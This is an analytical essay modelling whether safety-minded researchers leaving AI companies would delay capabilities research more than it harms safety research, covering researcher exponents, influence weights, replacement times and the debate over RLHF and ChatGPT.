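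AI systems can already do well on safety problems where progress can be scored. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, describe an open problem in AI safety on which Anthropic's models proposed and tested their own hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97 percent in five to seven days, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23 percent. But few problems in safety research have a score that a machine can raise. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run faster. If they are right, AI will probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

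### When AI systems do the research

The production function above counts people, but AI systems now do part of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. They also cite Anthropic's figures for the share of its research and development work that its model Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes it with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. According to a chart that Willison describes, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from nearly nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

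The companies report these figures about themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. The figures also measure activity, which can grow much faster than progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the lines of code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR (2026) estimates the effect on research output by treating code and everything else a researcher produces as two inputs, and giving code an exponent equal to the share of time spent coding. By this method, an eightfold increase in code raises research output 2.8-fold if the researcher spent half the day coding, and 1.7-fold if coding took a quarter of the day. These estimates are too high if the extra code is less useful than the old code.

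The improvements that AI finds may also be the easy ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples. Counting the agent's early successes would therefore exaggerate how much of the work it can take over. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it includes smaller speed-ups before then.

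The evidence on overall progress is mixed. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, which reports the company's tests of a model, finds no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Fist and Khan note that an earlier system card, for Mythos 5, suggests a new, steeper trend in capabilities, but that Epoch's index showed no recent speed-up as of August.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on that index raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is very likely an overestimate. Even if they were right, the gain would be only about 9 percent per point since early 2025. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls this calibration "very loose" and says the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models become more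 capable.

All this makes it harder to estimate how much research output is lost when a researcher leaves. If AI systems did half the labour and could do anything people do, losing 10 percent of the people would reduce total labour by only 5 percent. With an exponent of 0.4, research would then slow by 2 percent instead of 4.1 percent.

But AI systems can't yet do every research task. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all need doing, some of which only humans can do. In such a model, people come to concentrate on the tasks that limit overall progress, such as choosing experiments or checking results, and losing some of those people could slow research more than it does today. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2026), the effect of AI likewise depends on the share of tasks it performs,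 how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The exponent on people could therefore fall or rise as automation spreads, and an estimate from 2024 may already be out of date.

### The example with exponents

Suppose the exponent on researchers is 0.4 for capabilities research and 0.7 for safety research. The 0.4 is towards the upper end of what spending shares suggest. The 0.7 is a guess, because there seems to be no published estimate for safety research. It is based on the assumptions that safety research depends less on shared compute and that, in a field of 1,000 people, many questions have only one team working on them, so a departing researcher's work is less likely to be duplicated by others.

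When the 1,000 concerned capabilities researchers leave, capabilities research runs at 0.9^0.4, or 95.9 percent, of its old speed, and the new capability arrives about one month late instead of the 2.7 months in the headcount estimate. Safety research loses 300 of its 1,000 people and runs at 0.7^0.7, or 78 percent, of its old speed. By the time the capability arrives, safety researchers have done 81 percent of the work they would otherwise have done, compared with 78 percent in the headcount estimate. So the withdrawal looks slightly less harmful to safety research than it did by headcount, but it also delays the capability much less.

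The next table varies both exponents. Its last three columns give the safety work done by the time the capability arrives, as a percentage of what it would have been without the withdrawal.

| Capabilities exponent | Slowdown | Delay | Safety exponent 0.4 | Safety exponent 0.7 | Safety exponent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 percent | 0.5 months | 89 | 80 | 71 |
| 0.4 | 4.1 percent | 1.0 months | 90 | 81 | 73 |
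| 0.7 | 7.1 percent | 1.8 months | 93 | 84 | 75 |
| 1 | 10 percent | 2.7 months | 96 | 87 | 78 |

Safety research falls behind capabilities research in every case. For safety research to break even, the capabilities exponent would have to be about 3.4 times the safety exponent, which is hard to justify when capabilities research is the larger field and uses more compute. It is more promising to dispute the figure of 300 lost safety jobs. Safety research would break even if the withdrawal eliminated about 58 safety jobs, using exponents of 0.4 for capabilities and 0.7 for safety, or 100 jobs under the headcount method.

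The one-month estimate may be too high because it leaves out β. A field that progresses more slowly also uses up its easy ideas more slowly, so it regains some of its lost speed. If β is 1.01 and algorithmic efficiency would otherwise triple every year, keeping the workforce 10 percent smaller than it would have been delays progress by only about 0.4 months over two years. Safety research might recover in the same way, but without a measure of its output, nobody can estimate how quickly its ideas get harder to find.

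## Weighting researchers by influence

The estimates so far count everyone who leaves as one ordinary researcher. But some people who fear AI have founded companies or chosen the methods that thousands of others now work on, and losing them could slow capabilities research more than losing the same number of ordinary researchers. An influence weight is meant to correct for this. It is the number of ordinary researchers that one person counts as.

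### The formula

Suppose a group makes up a fraction p of a field's researchers, each member counts as w ordinary researchers, and everyone outside the group counts as one. If progress is proportional to the weighted number of researchers, the group's output share is

pw/(pw + 1 − p).

In the hypothetical example, the 1,000 concerned capabilities researchers are 10 percent of their field. With a weight of 5, they count as 5,000 people. The other 9,000 still count as 9,000, so the concerned group provides 5,000 of 14,000 units, or 36 percent. It's safer to read this as a share of research input than of research speed, since research usually slows by less than its loss of people. With the capabilities exponent of 0.4, losing that share leaves research at 0.64^0.4, or 84 percent, of its old speed. The new capability then arrives 4.6 months late, compared with one month when everyone counts equally.

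The weight in the formula is the influence of a concerned researcher relative to the average researcher outside the group. If concerned researchers are a tenth of the field and have five times the influence of the average member of the whole field, themselves included, they provide half the input. Their weight in the formula is then 9, and the delay is 7.7 months.

A high weight is also hard to reconcile with a low exponent. The exponent is low partly because researchers duplicate each other's work, but researchers usually get a high weight because they do things nobody else would have done. If losing 36 percent of the input slowed research by 36 percent, the delay would be 13 months instead of 4.6. That is probably too high, because the remaining researchers would each have more compute no matter who left. But 4.6 months may be too low for a group that deserves a weight of 5.

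Weighting researchers by influence also changes Greenblatt's 10 percent ceiling on how much safety researchers could speed up capabilities work. If each safety researcher counted as five capabilities researchers, the ceiling would rise to 50 percent.

### The dispute over OpenAI and Anthropic

Nikola Jurkovic, who has organised AI safety groups for students, thinks now is an especially good time to encourage smart friends to switch to AI safety. Commenters in an online exchange disagreed about how much recruits of this kind would speed up AI.

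One commenter argued that safety researchers make up a small share of the people advancing capabilities and a much larger share of the people doing safety research. The effect of a piece of safety research on safety is therefore probably more important than its effect on capabilities, unless it has no plausible way of helping. Paul Christiano had made much the same argument about himself in *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session held shortly after he left OpenAI, where he managed the alignment team. He said he would be a small part of the effort to advance AI even if he worked on it full time, which he didn't, but was a much larger part of the work that people would miss if AI arrived sooner. He made an exception if alignment work isn't really helping, but said he would then have more important reasons to stop.

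A reader of Christiano's answer objected that if people who worry about AI are right, they have understood something important about how AI will develop that most machine learning researchers have missed. They might then be able to advance capabilities as much as a far larger part of the field could. The reader still accepted Christiano's overall conclusion, but the objection is serious because the insight that makes someone good at safety research could also give them a high weight in capabilities research.

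A critic in the exchange about recruits went further and wanted to count helping to create companies like OpenAI and Anthropic as capabilities work. The critic argued that these two companies account for a huge proportion of the past decade's capabilities progress, and that safety researchers have been closely involved with both. By that count, the safety community did a very significant fraction of the decade's capabilities work, even though few of its members trained models. The critic said the argument from small numbers may have been plausible before Anthropic existed and was much more plausible before OpenAI existed.

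The critic gave no figure. To turn a claim like this into a weight, the formula can be run backwards. A group that makes up a fraction p of the field and accounts for a share S of its progress has a weight of

w = S(1 − p)/(p(1 − S)).

If safety-minded people made up 5 percent of the field and accounted for 30 percent of its progress, their weight was about 8. If they made up 1 percent, it was about 42. So people who agree on the share of progress can still get very different weights if they disagree about who belonged to the community or the field.

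The first commenter agreed that the safety community had once been very influential, but thought this was because hardly anyone else took artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, seriously. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was writing about AGI at length and accounted for a large share of the discussion. His audience included many talented people who could go on to work on capabilities. The commenter thought he had probably brought AGI closer, but that the safety field he helped build more than made up for it. Today many machine learning researchers and employees of the leading companies already expect AGI, so one more person persuaded by a friend to work on safety should speed it up much less. The commenter wasn't certain of this, and granted that Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, had correctly predicted in 2021 that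 safety researchers would speed AI up quite a bit.

The critic answered that expecting AGI because colleagues do is different from thinking about it independently. Independent thinkers work out what advanced AI will look like, which gives the field a plan for what to build next, and they often build it themselves. Researchers who talk about AGI because it has become respectable are much worse at this. The critic's example was recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could speed up their own development by improving AI. According to the critic, most researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI didn't take this idea seriously but people at Anthropic did, which helped Anthropic catch up with both from far behind. The critic also thought Barnes was underestimating how much METR's own work speeds up AI development.

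The example is out of date. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the 2026 letter about pacing automated AI development, so the idea is now common at a company that was supposed to neglect it. The critic could reply that independent thinkers have since moved on to another idea their colleagues still find strange. That may be true, but it's hard to base a weight on an idea nobody has identified.

### What the history shows

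In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Richard Ngo makes the most detailed case that safety-minded people had a great deal of influence. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing capabilities at both companies and at Anthropic.

Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever were mainly responsible for OpenAI's first GPT model. Dario Amodei, lead author on an early AI safety paper and now head of Anthropic, then pushed OpenAI to build the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3. He justified this in significant part by arguing that stronger models would help alignment research. He led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. Before leaving OpenAI, he released a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as they get bigger. Ngo thinks this paper did a lot to convince academics that AGI was plausible.

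DeepMind's senior scientists mostly expected AGI to come from agents that learn in virtual worlds, and the company paid relatively little attention to GPT-1 or even GPT-2. In 2019, Jan Leike, a safety researcher there, gave a talk arguing that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo remembers that almost nobody except co-founder Shane Legg was sympathetic. Another safety researcher, Geoffrey Irving, then arrived from OpenAI. He knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and he urged his new colleagues to catch up. In 2020, he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

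This makes it hard to believe that Amodei and Irving each counted as only one ordinary researcher. Christiano's remark about being a small part of the effort seems to describe people like them poorly. But Ngo mostly picks examples from projects that succeeded, and he mentions one that didn't. Legg, who had given talks warning about the risks of AGI, also started a secretive team at DeepMind to pursue AGI through simulated worlds. For a while the team worked on Gaia, an enormous game world where agents were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. An average weight for safety-minded researchers has to include the people who worked on Gaia as well as those who built GPT-3.

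Irving's case also shows how easily a history can count the same influence twice. He was persuasive at DeepMind partly because he knew what OpenAI had already built. If Amodei gets full credit for making OpenAI's models larger, and Irving gets full credit for DeepMind's response, Irving's credit includes some of Amodei's influence.

Some readers of Ngo's preceding post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, questioned what he was comparing the past with. One asked how the balance between alignment and capabilities would have looked if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another suggested that alignment researchers advanced capabilities more than alignment simply because capabilities were much easier to advance, especially when models were weak. If safety-minded people made rapid progress because they arrived early, when there were plenty of easy things to do,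 later arrivals with the same views and talent should get less weight, since they shouldn't expect to do as well.

Ngo distrusts arguments of this sort. He thinks that people who treat an outcome as inevitable stop caring whether they contribute to it, and end up contributing a great deal. He recommends assuming that a choice represents the choices of many other people, who may copy it or reason the same way. For an estimate, it seems better to add those people to the number who leave than to increase the first person's weight. If one resignation leads four colleagues to resign, five people have left, and some of them may be much less influential than the first. Ngo also says it is worse to underestimate one's influence than to overestimate it, because people who underestimate it make choices that matter more than they realise. That may be good advice for someone deciding how carefully to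 act, but it doesn't justify a higher weight in the formula, and it applies equally to people's influence on safety research.

The post *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) argues, in reply to Ngo, that the community had less power than he supposes. On Epoch's capabilities index, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 drew level with OpenAI's o3. The post doesn't class Meta or xAI as responsible companies, and Yann LeCun, who co-founded Meta's AI research group, was never convinced by the case for alignment. So people outside the safety community can build models nearly as good as those of the companies it influenced. But this doesn't show whether they would have built them when they did if OpenAI hadn't shown that large language models worked, since a company can match the leader's results while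 depending on the leader for its direction. xAI is also an odd example of a company outside the community's influence, because its founder, Elon Musk, had earlier co-founded OpenAI.

### Founders, staff and influence today

Even if safety-minded people accounted for a very large share of past progress, that share is the wrong weight for estimating the effect of their withdrawing today. Part of it comes from founding companies, and resigning doesn't undo that. OpenAI and Anthropic now have thousands of employees, large amounts of compute and established methods, which would remain if a founder left. The company would lose the founder's future work, which may contribute much less than starting the company did.

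Influence also varies widely around the average. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 concerned capabilities researchers are founders and research leaders who count as 81 people each, while the other 950 count as one each. The average weight is still 5, but the effect of a withdrawal depends on which of them leave.

| Who leaves | Share of input lost | Slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 36 percent | 16 percent | 4.6 months |
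| The 50 leaders only | 29 percent | 13 percent | 3.5 months |
| The other 950 only | 7 percent | 3 percent | 0.7 months |

On these numbers, one leader's departure delays the new capability by about 40 hours, and one ordinary researcher's by about half an hour. An engineer deciding whether to take a job should use the half-hour figure rather than the average. In another online discussion, a commenter who defended work at the leading companies made the same distinction. The commenter accepted that Anthropic's leaders had brought advanced AI significantly closer, but thought that one more employee would have very little effect on the timing and could have a relatively much larger effect on the risk.

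Most capabilities researchers who are concerned are in the engineer's position, and the most committed leaders may be the least likely to leave. A weight of 5 would then be far too high for those who do. But it could be too low if only one well-known research leader resigned.

Some people still have opportunities like those of the early founders. Ngo has talked to several people in AI governance who are considering starting a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. He also says that the investment firm Situational Awareness, which he counts among the safety people, put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production. Someone who gave up a project like that might delay AI more than hundreds of engineers could. So a few safety-minded people may not have lost influence since 2015, though the average one probably has.

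The formula also assumes that each person's weight stays the same whoever else leaves, which is doubtful for influence over a company's decisions. The reply to Ngo gives the hypothetical example of a dispute inside a company that worried employees would win if they made up half the staff, but they make up only 5 percent. A few of them leaving would not change the result, though it could if they made up 51 percent. Research output probably changes more gradually with the number of people, so it helps to separate a person's effect on a company's speed from their effect on its decisions.

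### Dividing the credit

Any weight calculated from past achievements depends on how the credit for them is divided. For example, a company with 10 founders and 990 other researchers might do 10 percent of a field's research. The company wouldn't exist without the founders, and it would have produced nothing without the other researchers. Crediting each group with the full 10 percent for this reason would count the company's output twice. If every company were treated this way, the field's output shares would add up to 200 percent, but the formula requires them to total 100 percent.

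GPT-3 had many necessary contributors, including the people who invented the transformer at Google, Radford and Sutskever, Amodei, the engineers who ran the training, the chip designers at Nvidia, and the investors who paid for it. It may be correct to say of each that GPT-3 wouldn't have existed when it did without their contribution, but giving each of them full credit on that basis would count GPT-3 several times.

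The right way to estimate the effect of a withdrawal is to remove everyone who would leave together and ask how much later the work would have happened without them. This avoids double counting within the group. It also doesn't require deciding how much praise or blame each person deserves, which much of the dispute about OpenAI and Anthropic seems to concern. Responsibility can be very different from effect. If two companies were about to make the same discovery, each is fully responsible for what it did, but stopping only one would have made little difference to when the discovery happened.

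Because improvements multiply, their shares of progress should be compared using logarithms. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019. If a single idea had contributed a tenfold reduction, other improvements would account for the remaining factor of 70, and the idea's share would be ln 10/ln 700, or 35 percent. One team with one very good idea could therefore account for a third of seven years' progress on this measure. By contrast, the improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun average about 4 percent each. If most progress comes in steps of that size, few individuals deserve a high weight, but if it comes mostly from a handful of ideas, the people behind those ideas do. Even then, the inventors' own influence could be smaller than 35 percent, because someone else might have had the idea a year later.

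In 2023 an online commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence had caused, or would soon cause, three to five months of acceleration within about nine months, mainly because its products put pressure on OpenAI to release something better. If that were right, nine months of progress would have taken 12 to 14 months without Anthropic, so the company was responsible for 25 to 36 percent of the speed. This seems too high for a company that was still behind OpenAI, and new product features aren't the same as research progress. But the guess does account for how a company can speed up the field by making its rivals work harder, which a count of researchers leaves out.

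Anyone who counts the founding of Anthropic as capabilities work should also count the safety research the company made possible. One reader of Ngo's earlier post made this point, writing that Anthropic had produced more good alignment work than whatever company would have taken its place. Nearly a third of the safety staff Glass.ai counted at four leading companies were at Anthropic. Without Anthropic, some of its safety staff would presumably still have done safety research elsewhere, and some of its engineers would still have built models.

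### Fields that lost a star

Better evidence about influential people comes from the life sciences. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to research fields after an eminent scientist died prematurely. Early deaths are useful to study because they remove a leading researcher for reasons that usually have nothing to do with how promising the field is, whereas when a scientist resigns, the field may already be in decline.

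The working-paper version covers the subfields of 452 star academic life scientists. After a star's death, the scientist's collaborators published far fewer articles in the field, but people who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more on average. These additional articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many came from scientists who hadn't been active in the field before. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the field's leadership while the star was alive. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that stars tend to hold on to their positions a bit too long.

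This suggests that a star's own output is a poor guide to what a field loses without them. A weight based on the star's papers, or on those of the group around them, would predict a large loss. That prediction would be right for the collaborators, but it would miss the outsiders' work, which at least partly made up for the loss. Some of the star's influence had consisted of keeping other people's ideas out of the field.

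But the comparison with AI is loose. Outsiders could enter a biology subfield because the questions and most of the results were public, whereas someone who wants to compete with a frontier AI company needs a lot of compute and doesn't know the company's secrets. The newcomers in biology may also have left other subfields, so the study doesn't rule out a loss to science as a whole. A group withdrawal might remove a star's collaborators along with the star, while a death removes only the star. And a capabilities researcher who quits can still start another company, as several people did when they left OpenAI to found Anthropic.

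The same effect could appear in safety research. A participant in the 2021 session asked Christiano to imagine that his research had turned out to be bad for the world. He thought the most plausible explanation was that he had crowded out people who would have done a better job. Newcomers might feel, for example, that nobody would take them seriously unless they engaged with his writing. He listed last the possibility that his alignment work would significantly hasten dangerous AI, which would rank much higher in Ngo's account of the following years. If Christiano was right about crowding out, the departure of a leading safety researcher would also do less harm than the person's reputation suggests.

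### Weights for safety research

Critics of withdrawal can also weight researchers by influence. In the example, 300 of the 1,000 safety researchers lose their jobs. If each of them counts as three ordinary safety researchers, they provide 900 of the 1,600 units of research input, so safety research loses 56 percent of its input instead of 30. With the safety exponent of 0.7, progress slows by 44 percent instead of 22.

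A weight above 1 is plausible because the jobs that depend on concerned colleagues are probably mostly inside AI companies. Christiano thought strong teams working on the most advanced models were especially valuable, for two reasons. If alignment is not very hard, companies may still fail by doing it badly under pressure, and such teams make that less likely. If it is hard, someone will have to test new ideas on real models and get companies to use them.

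Ngo would probably choose a weight below 1. He praises Anthropic's early interpretability research, but he thinks far more of its alignment researchers' work blurs the line between alignment and capabilities. If he is right, the 300 should count for less on the safety side and also count on the capabilities side. If each of them advances capabilities as much as an ordinary capabilities researcher, the withdrawal removes 1,300 of 10,300 people from capabilities work, or 12.6 percent instead of 10, before any weighting.

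It is possible to work out how influential the concerned capabilities researchers would have to be for both kinds of research to slow equally. First ignore the exponents and leave the safety researchers unweighted. Safety research loses 30 percent of its input, so capabilities research must lose 30 percent too:

0.1w/(0.1w + 0.9) = 0.3.

Solving this gives a weight of about 3.9. With the exponents, capabilities research must slow to 0.7^0.7 of its old speed to match safety research. The remaining input, raised to the power 0.4, must equal 0.7^0.7, so the remaining input is 0.7^(0.7/0.4), or about 54 percent of the original. The concerned researchers must therefore have provided the other 46 percent, which requires a weight of about 7.8. This weight is higher because capabilities research has a lower exponent, so losing people slows it less.

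| Weight of the 300 safety researchers | Break-even weight on raw shares | Break-even weight with exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 11.6 | 29 |

On raw shares, only the ratio of the two weights matters, so weighting only one side is misleading. The concerned capabilities researchers must be about 3.9 times as influential in their field as the 300 safety researchers are in theirs. Amodei and Irving had unusual influence on capabilities, but Amodei also helped start a new approach to safety research, and Irving proposed a well-known method for supervising AI systems. Because safety research was such a small field then, their weight there may have been even higher.

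The next table shows the example with a range of capabilities weights and both exponents. The last two columns give the safety work done by the time the capability arrives, as a percentage of what would have been done without the withdrawal.

| Capabilities weight | Share of input lost | Delay | Safety weight 1 | Safety weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 1.0 months | 81 | 58 |
| 2 | 18 percent | 2.0 months | 84 | 61 |
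| 5 | 36 percent | 4.6 months | 93 | 67 |
| 10 | 53 percent | 8.4 months | 105 | 76 |
| 20 | 69 percent | 14.3 months | 124 | 90 |

A weight of 10 or more may be reasonable for a small group of founders and research leaders. For 1,000 people, it would mean that a tenth of the field provides over half the input, and most of the people who would leave today are staff, not founders or research leaders. A weight between 1 and 3 seems more likely for a group that large. At that weight, safety research in the example still slows by more than capabilities research, even if the 300 safety researchers get no extra weight. The weight would matter less if the withdrawal eliminated fewer safety jobs. If it eliminated 50 instead of 300, capabilities research would slow by more than safety research even with everyone weighted equally.

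## Who would do the work instead

The estimates so far assume that nobody takes over the work of the people who withdraw. Usually somebody does, sooner or later, and this replacement can remove much of the delay. If a researcher leaves a piece of work undone, the delay is roughly

delay = T × f,

where T is the time until someone else does the work and f is the fraction by which progress slows in the meantime. Suppose another team would develop the same method six months later. If all progress stopped without the method, the delay would be six months. If progress ran only a tenth slower without it, the delay would be 0.6 months, or about 18 days.

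### Workers, discoveries and products

Suppose a company takes three months to replace an engineer who leaves, and the new engineer does 80 percent as much work as the old one would have. Over two years, the company loses 7.2 months of work (the first three months plus a fifth of the remaining 21), so it replaces 70 percent of the work the first engineer would have done. The field as a whole may replace less. If the new engineer came from another AI company, that company now has a vacancy, and the field recovers the work only when someone joins from outside capabilities research.

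Companies that keep going may also find it easier to hire. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that if Anthropic pulled out, a rival that didn't care about the risks would be delighted, because it would have a better chance of winning and of recruiting people who want to work at the frontier.

For a discovery, T is the time until someone else makes it, which is hard to estimate from the historical record. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* puts seven months between GPT-3's publication in May 2020 and the completion of a better model, DeepMind's Gopher. But the researcher behind the figures, asked by a reader, guessed that knowing GPT-3 existed had sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18. So without GPT-3, DeepMind might have finished Gopher about 13 months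 after May 2020. The observed gap between a leader and a follower underestimates T whenever the follower learned something from the leader.

A product is different because another product can have the same effect on customers and investors without using the same invention. If OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, another chatbot or the next model might have caused a similar rush of money into AI. So a method could be hard to replace even if the product that made it famous was easy to replace, or the reverse. Much of the dispute over RLHF stems from this difference.

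### The dispute over RLHF

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. His critics in the safety community said that RLHF had brought dangerous AI closer by making AI more useful and profitable. Christiano wanted to study harder problems, such as how people could supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. Most proposals for doing so train a model on expensive human judgments, and before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this was impractical. He built the simple version, RLHF, to get work on the harder problems started.

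Christiano expects safety research to account for only a small part of capabilities progress, because safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and extra effort in the field brings diminishing returns. He also thought that RLHF hadn't mattered much commercially when he worked on it, and that other people would have developed it by the time it became commercially important. In a footnote he "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

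Soon afterwards he put numbers on the general argument, in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture. He supposed that safety researchers make up 1 to 10 percent of all AI researchers, and that each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly. He then supposed that a month's acceleration of capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month's acceleration of safety research does good. On these assumptions, the harm is 1 to 10 percent of the benefit of safety research. He himself estimated about 1 percent, because chips, products and newly trained people also drive progress.

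Christiano thinks his critics mostly disagree with the estimate that safety researchers advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would if they were trying to. If they advanced capabilities by the full amount, the harm would be 10 to 100 percent of the benefit, and he said critics often seem to assume ten times more than that for the best alignment work. The critics' best example is RLHF.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the effect was large. He said that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, and attributed most of that to RLHF. He added that no other capabilities-focused company had set up RLHF in the year and a half between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, which he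 didn't count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

ChatGPT was a success. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites an estimate of 100 million users two months after launch, and mentions a $10 billion deal between OpenAI and Microsoft. Habryka's $10 billion is a separate figure, by which he meant additional spending across the whole industry, much of it inside Google.

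Christiano accepted that ChatGPT had mattered but gave other reasons for its success. OpenAI had trained it to talk with ordinary users instead of serving developers, and had made it easy to try. The public also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He argued that people would have noticed eventually, probably by the release of GPT-4. On this view, ChatGPT as a product had a T of a few months, regardless of who invented RLHF.

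### From dollars to weeks

Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought this could vary by about half from year to year, and that successful products explained about half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. Attributing $10 billion to ChatGPT therefore gave it 8 to 20 percent of the variation due to products, which seemed reasonable to him for by far the biggest AI product in years.

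Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was defining investment so broadly. Under that definition, $10 billion is a 2 to 5 percent increase, which he was probably happy to accept. He guessed that the increase would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that not releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

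The formula for research speed provides a check on the first of these conversions. On a 24-month path with an exponent of 0.4 on investment, 2 to 5 percent more money saves 0.8 to 2 weeks, close to Christiano's figure. But money buys chips as well as researchers, so the exponent on investment should be higher than the exponent on researchers alone. With an exponent of 1, the saving is 2 to 5 weeks. On a ten-year path, each saving would be five times as large if the extra investment lasted that long. Two people who agree on how much ChatGPT increased investment could therefore disagree on how many weeks it saved because they expect AGI at different times.

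Habryka thought the extra money would have three to five times the effect of average AI investment, because much of it would go directly into building AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by that range gives three to ten weeks. Habryka's own estimate was eight to 16 weeks, because he also expected the money to attract more money and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more drastically. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after seeing how quickly it had gained users.

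Another commenter thought the investment total was inflated. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, paid salaries of $300,000, and spent twice as much on equipment as on pay, each would need to hire about 55,000 people, when their whole workforces were only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that all the major companies together invested $50 billion. A smaller total would mean that ChatGPT either added less than $10 billion or raised investment by a larger percentage, so this correction doesn't clearly favor either side.

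These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the effect of RLHF is smaller. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks. What Christiano's absence would have changed also depends on how soon others would have developed RLHF or something that worked nearly as well.

### Would supervised training have been enough?

The main alternative to RLHF was supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. Christiano thought a ChatGPT trained this way on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Habryka disagreed and called this the likely crux. He thought supervised training made it much harder to stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

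Some evidence comes from two models that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. OpenAI used supervised training for text-davinci-002 and RLHF for text-davinci-003. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days agreed, and had found the step from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 much larger. But another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in small Turing tests, in which a model tries to pass for a person, while ChatGPT seemed to them qualitatively better at dialogue from the day of its release.

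The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, which one commenter counted as a kind of reinforcement learning. The two models may also have had different training data.

Habryka later cited Sydney, the chatbot notorious for hostile replies in Microsoft's search engine Bing. The writer Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed that supervised training didn't produce a viable product. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, noting that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA didn't, although neither had RLHF. Habryka offered to bet that Sydney's failures would remain far worse than ChatGPT's if Microsoft tried to fix them with supervised training alone.

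One commenter suggested that the two methods produce similar good answers but RLHF is better at preventing bad ones. This would explain why the two text-davinci models scored similarly on ordinary tasks while Sydney embarrassed Microsoft. It also partly supports Habryka, since a large company may care more about the worst answers when deciding whether to release a product.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about what John Schulman would have done. Schulman led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have used RLHF or something equally good, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have held back if Christiano had argued that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. Habryka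 would have found RLHF teams without ties to Christiano more convincing examples. This matters a lot for a group withdrawal, because some of the people most likely to replace a concerned researcher are also concerned and may be leaving too.

In 2024 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools for adapting its models. Schulman said that someone with access to GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, could have made something "pretty close", but that the work would have been "non-trivial". A single round of training on human-written answers wouldn't have been enough. People would have had to correct the model's own answers and train it again, several times over, which he said looks a bit more like reinforcement learning.

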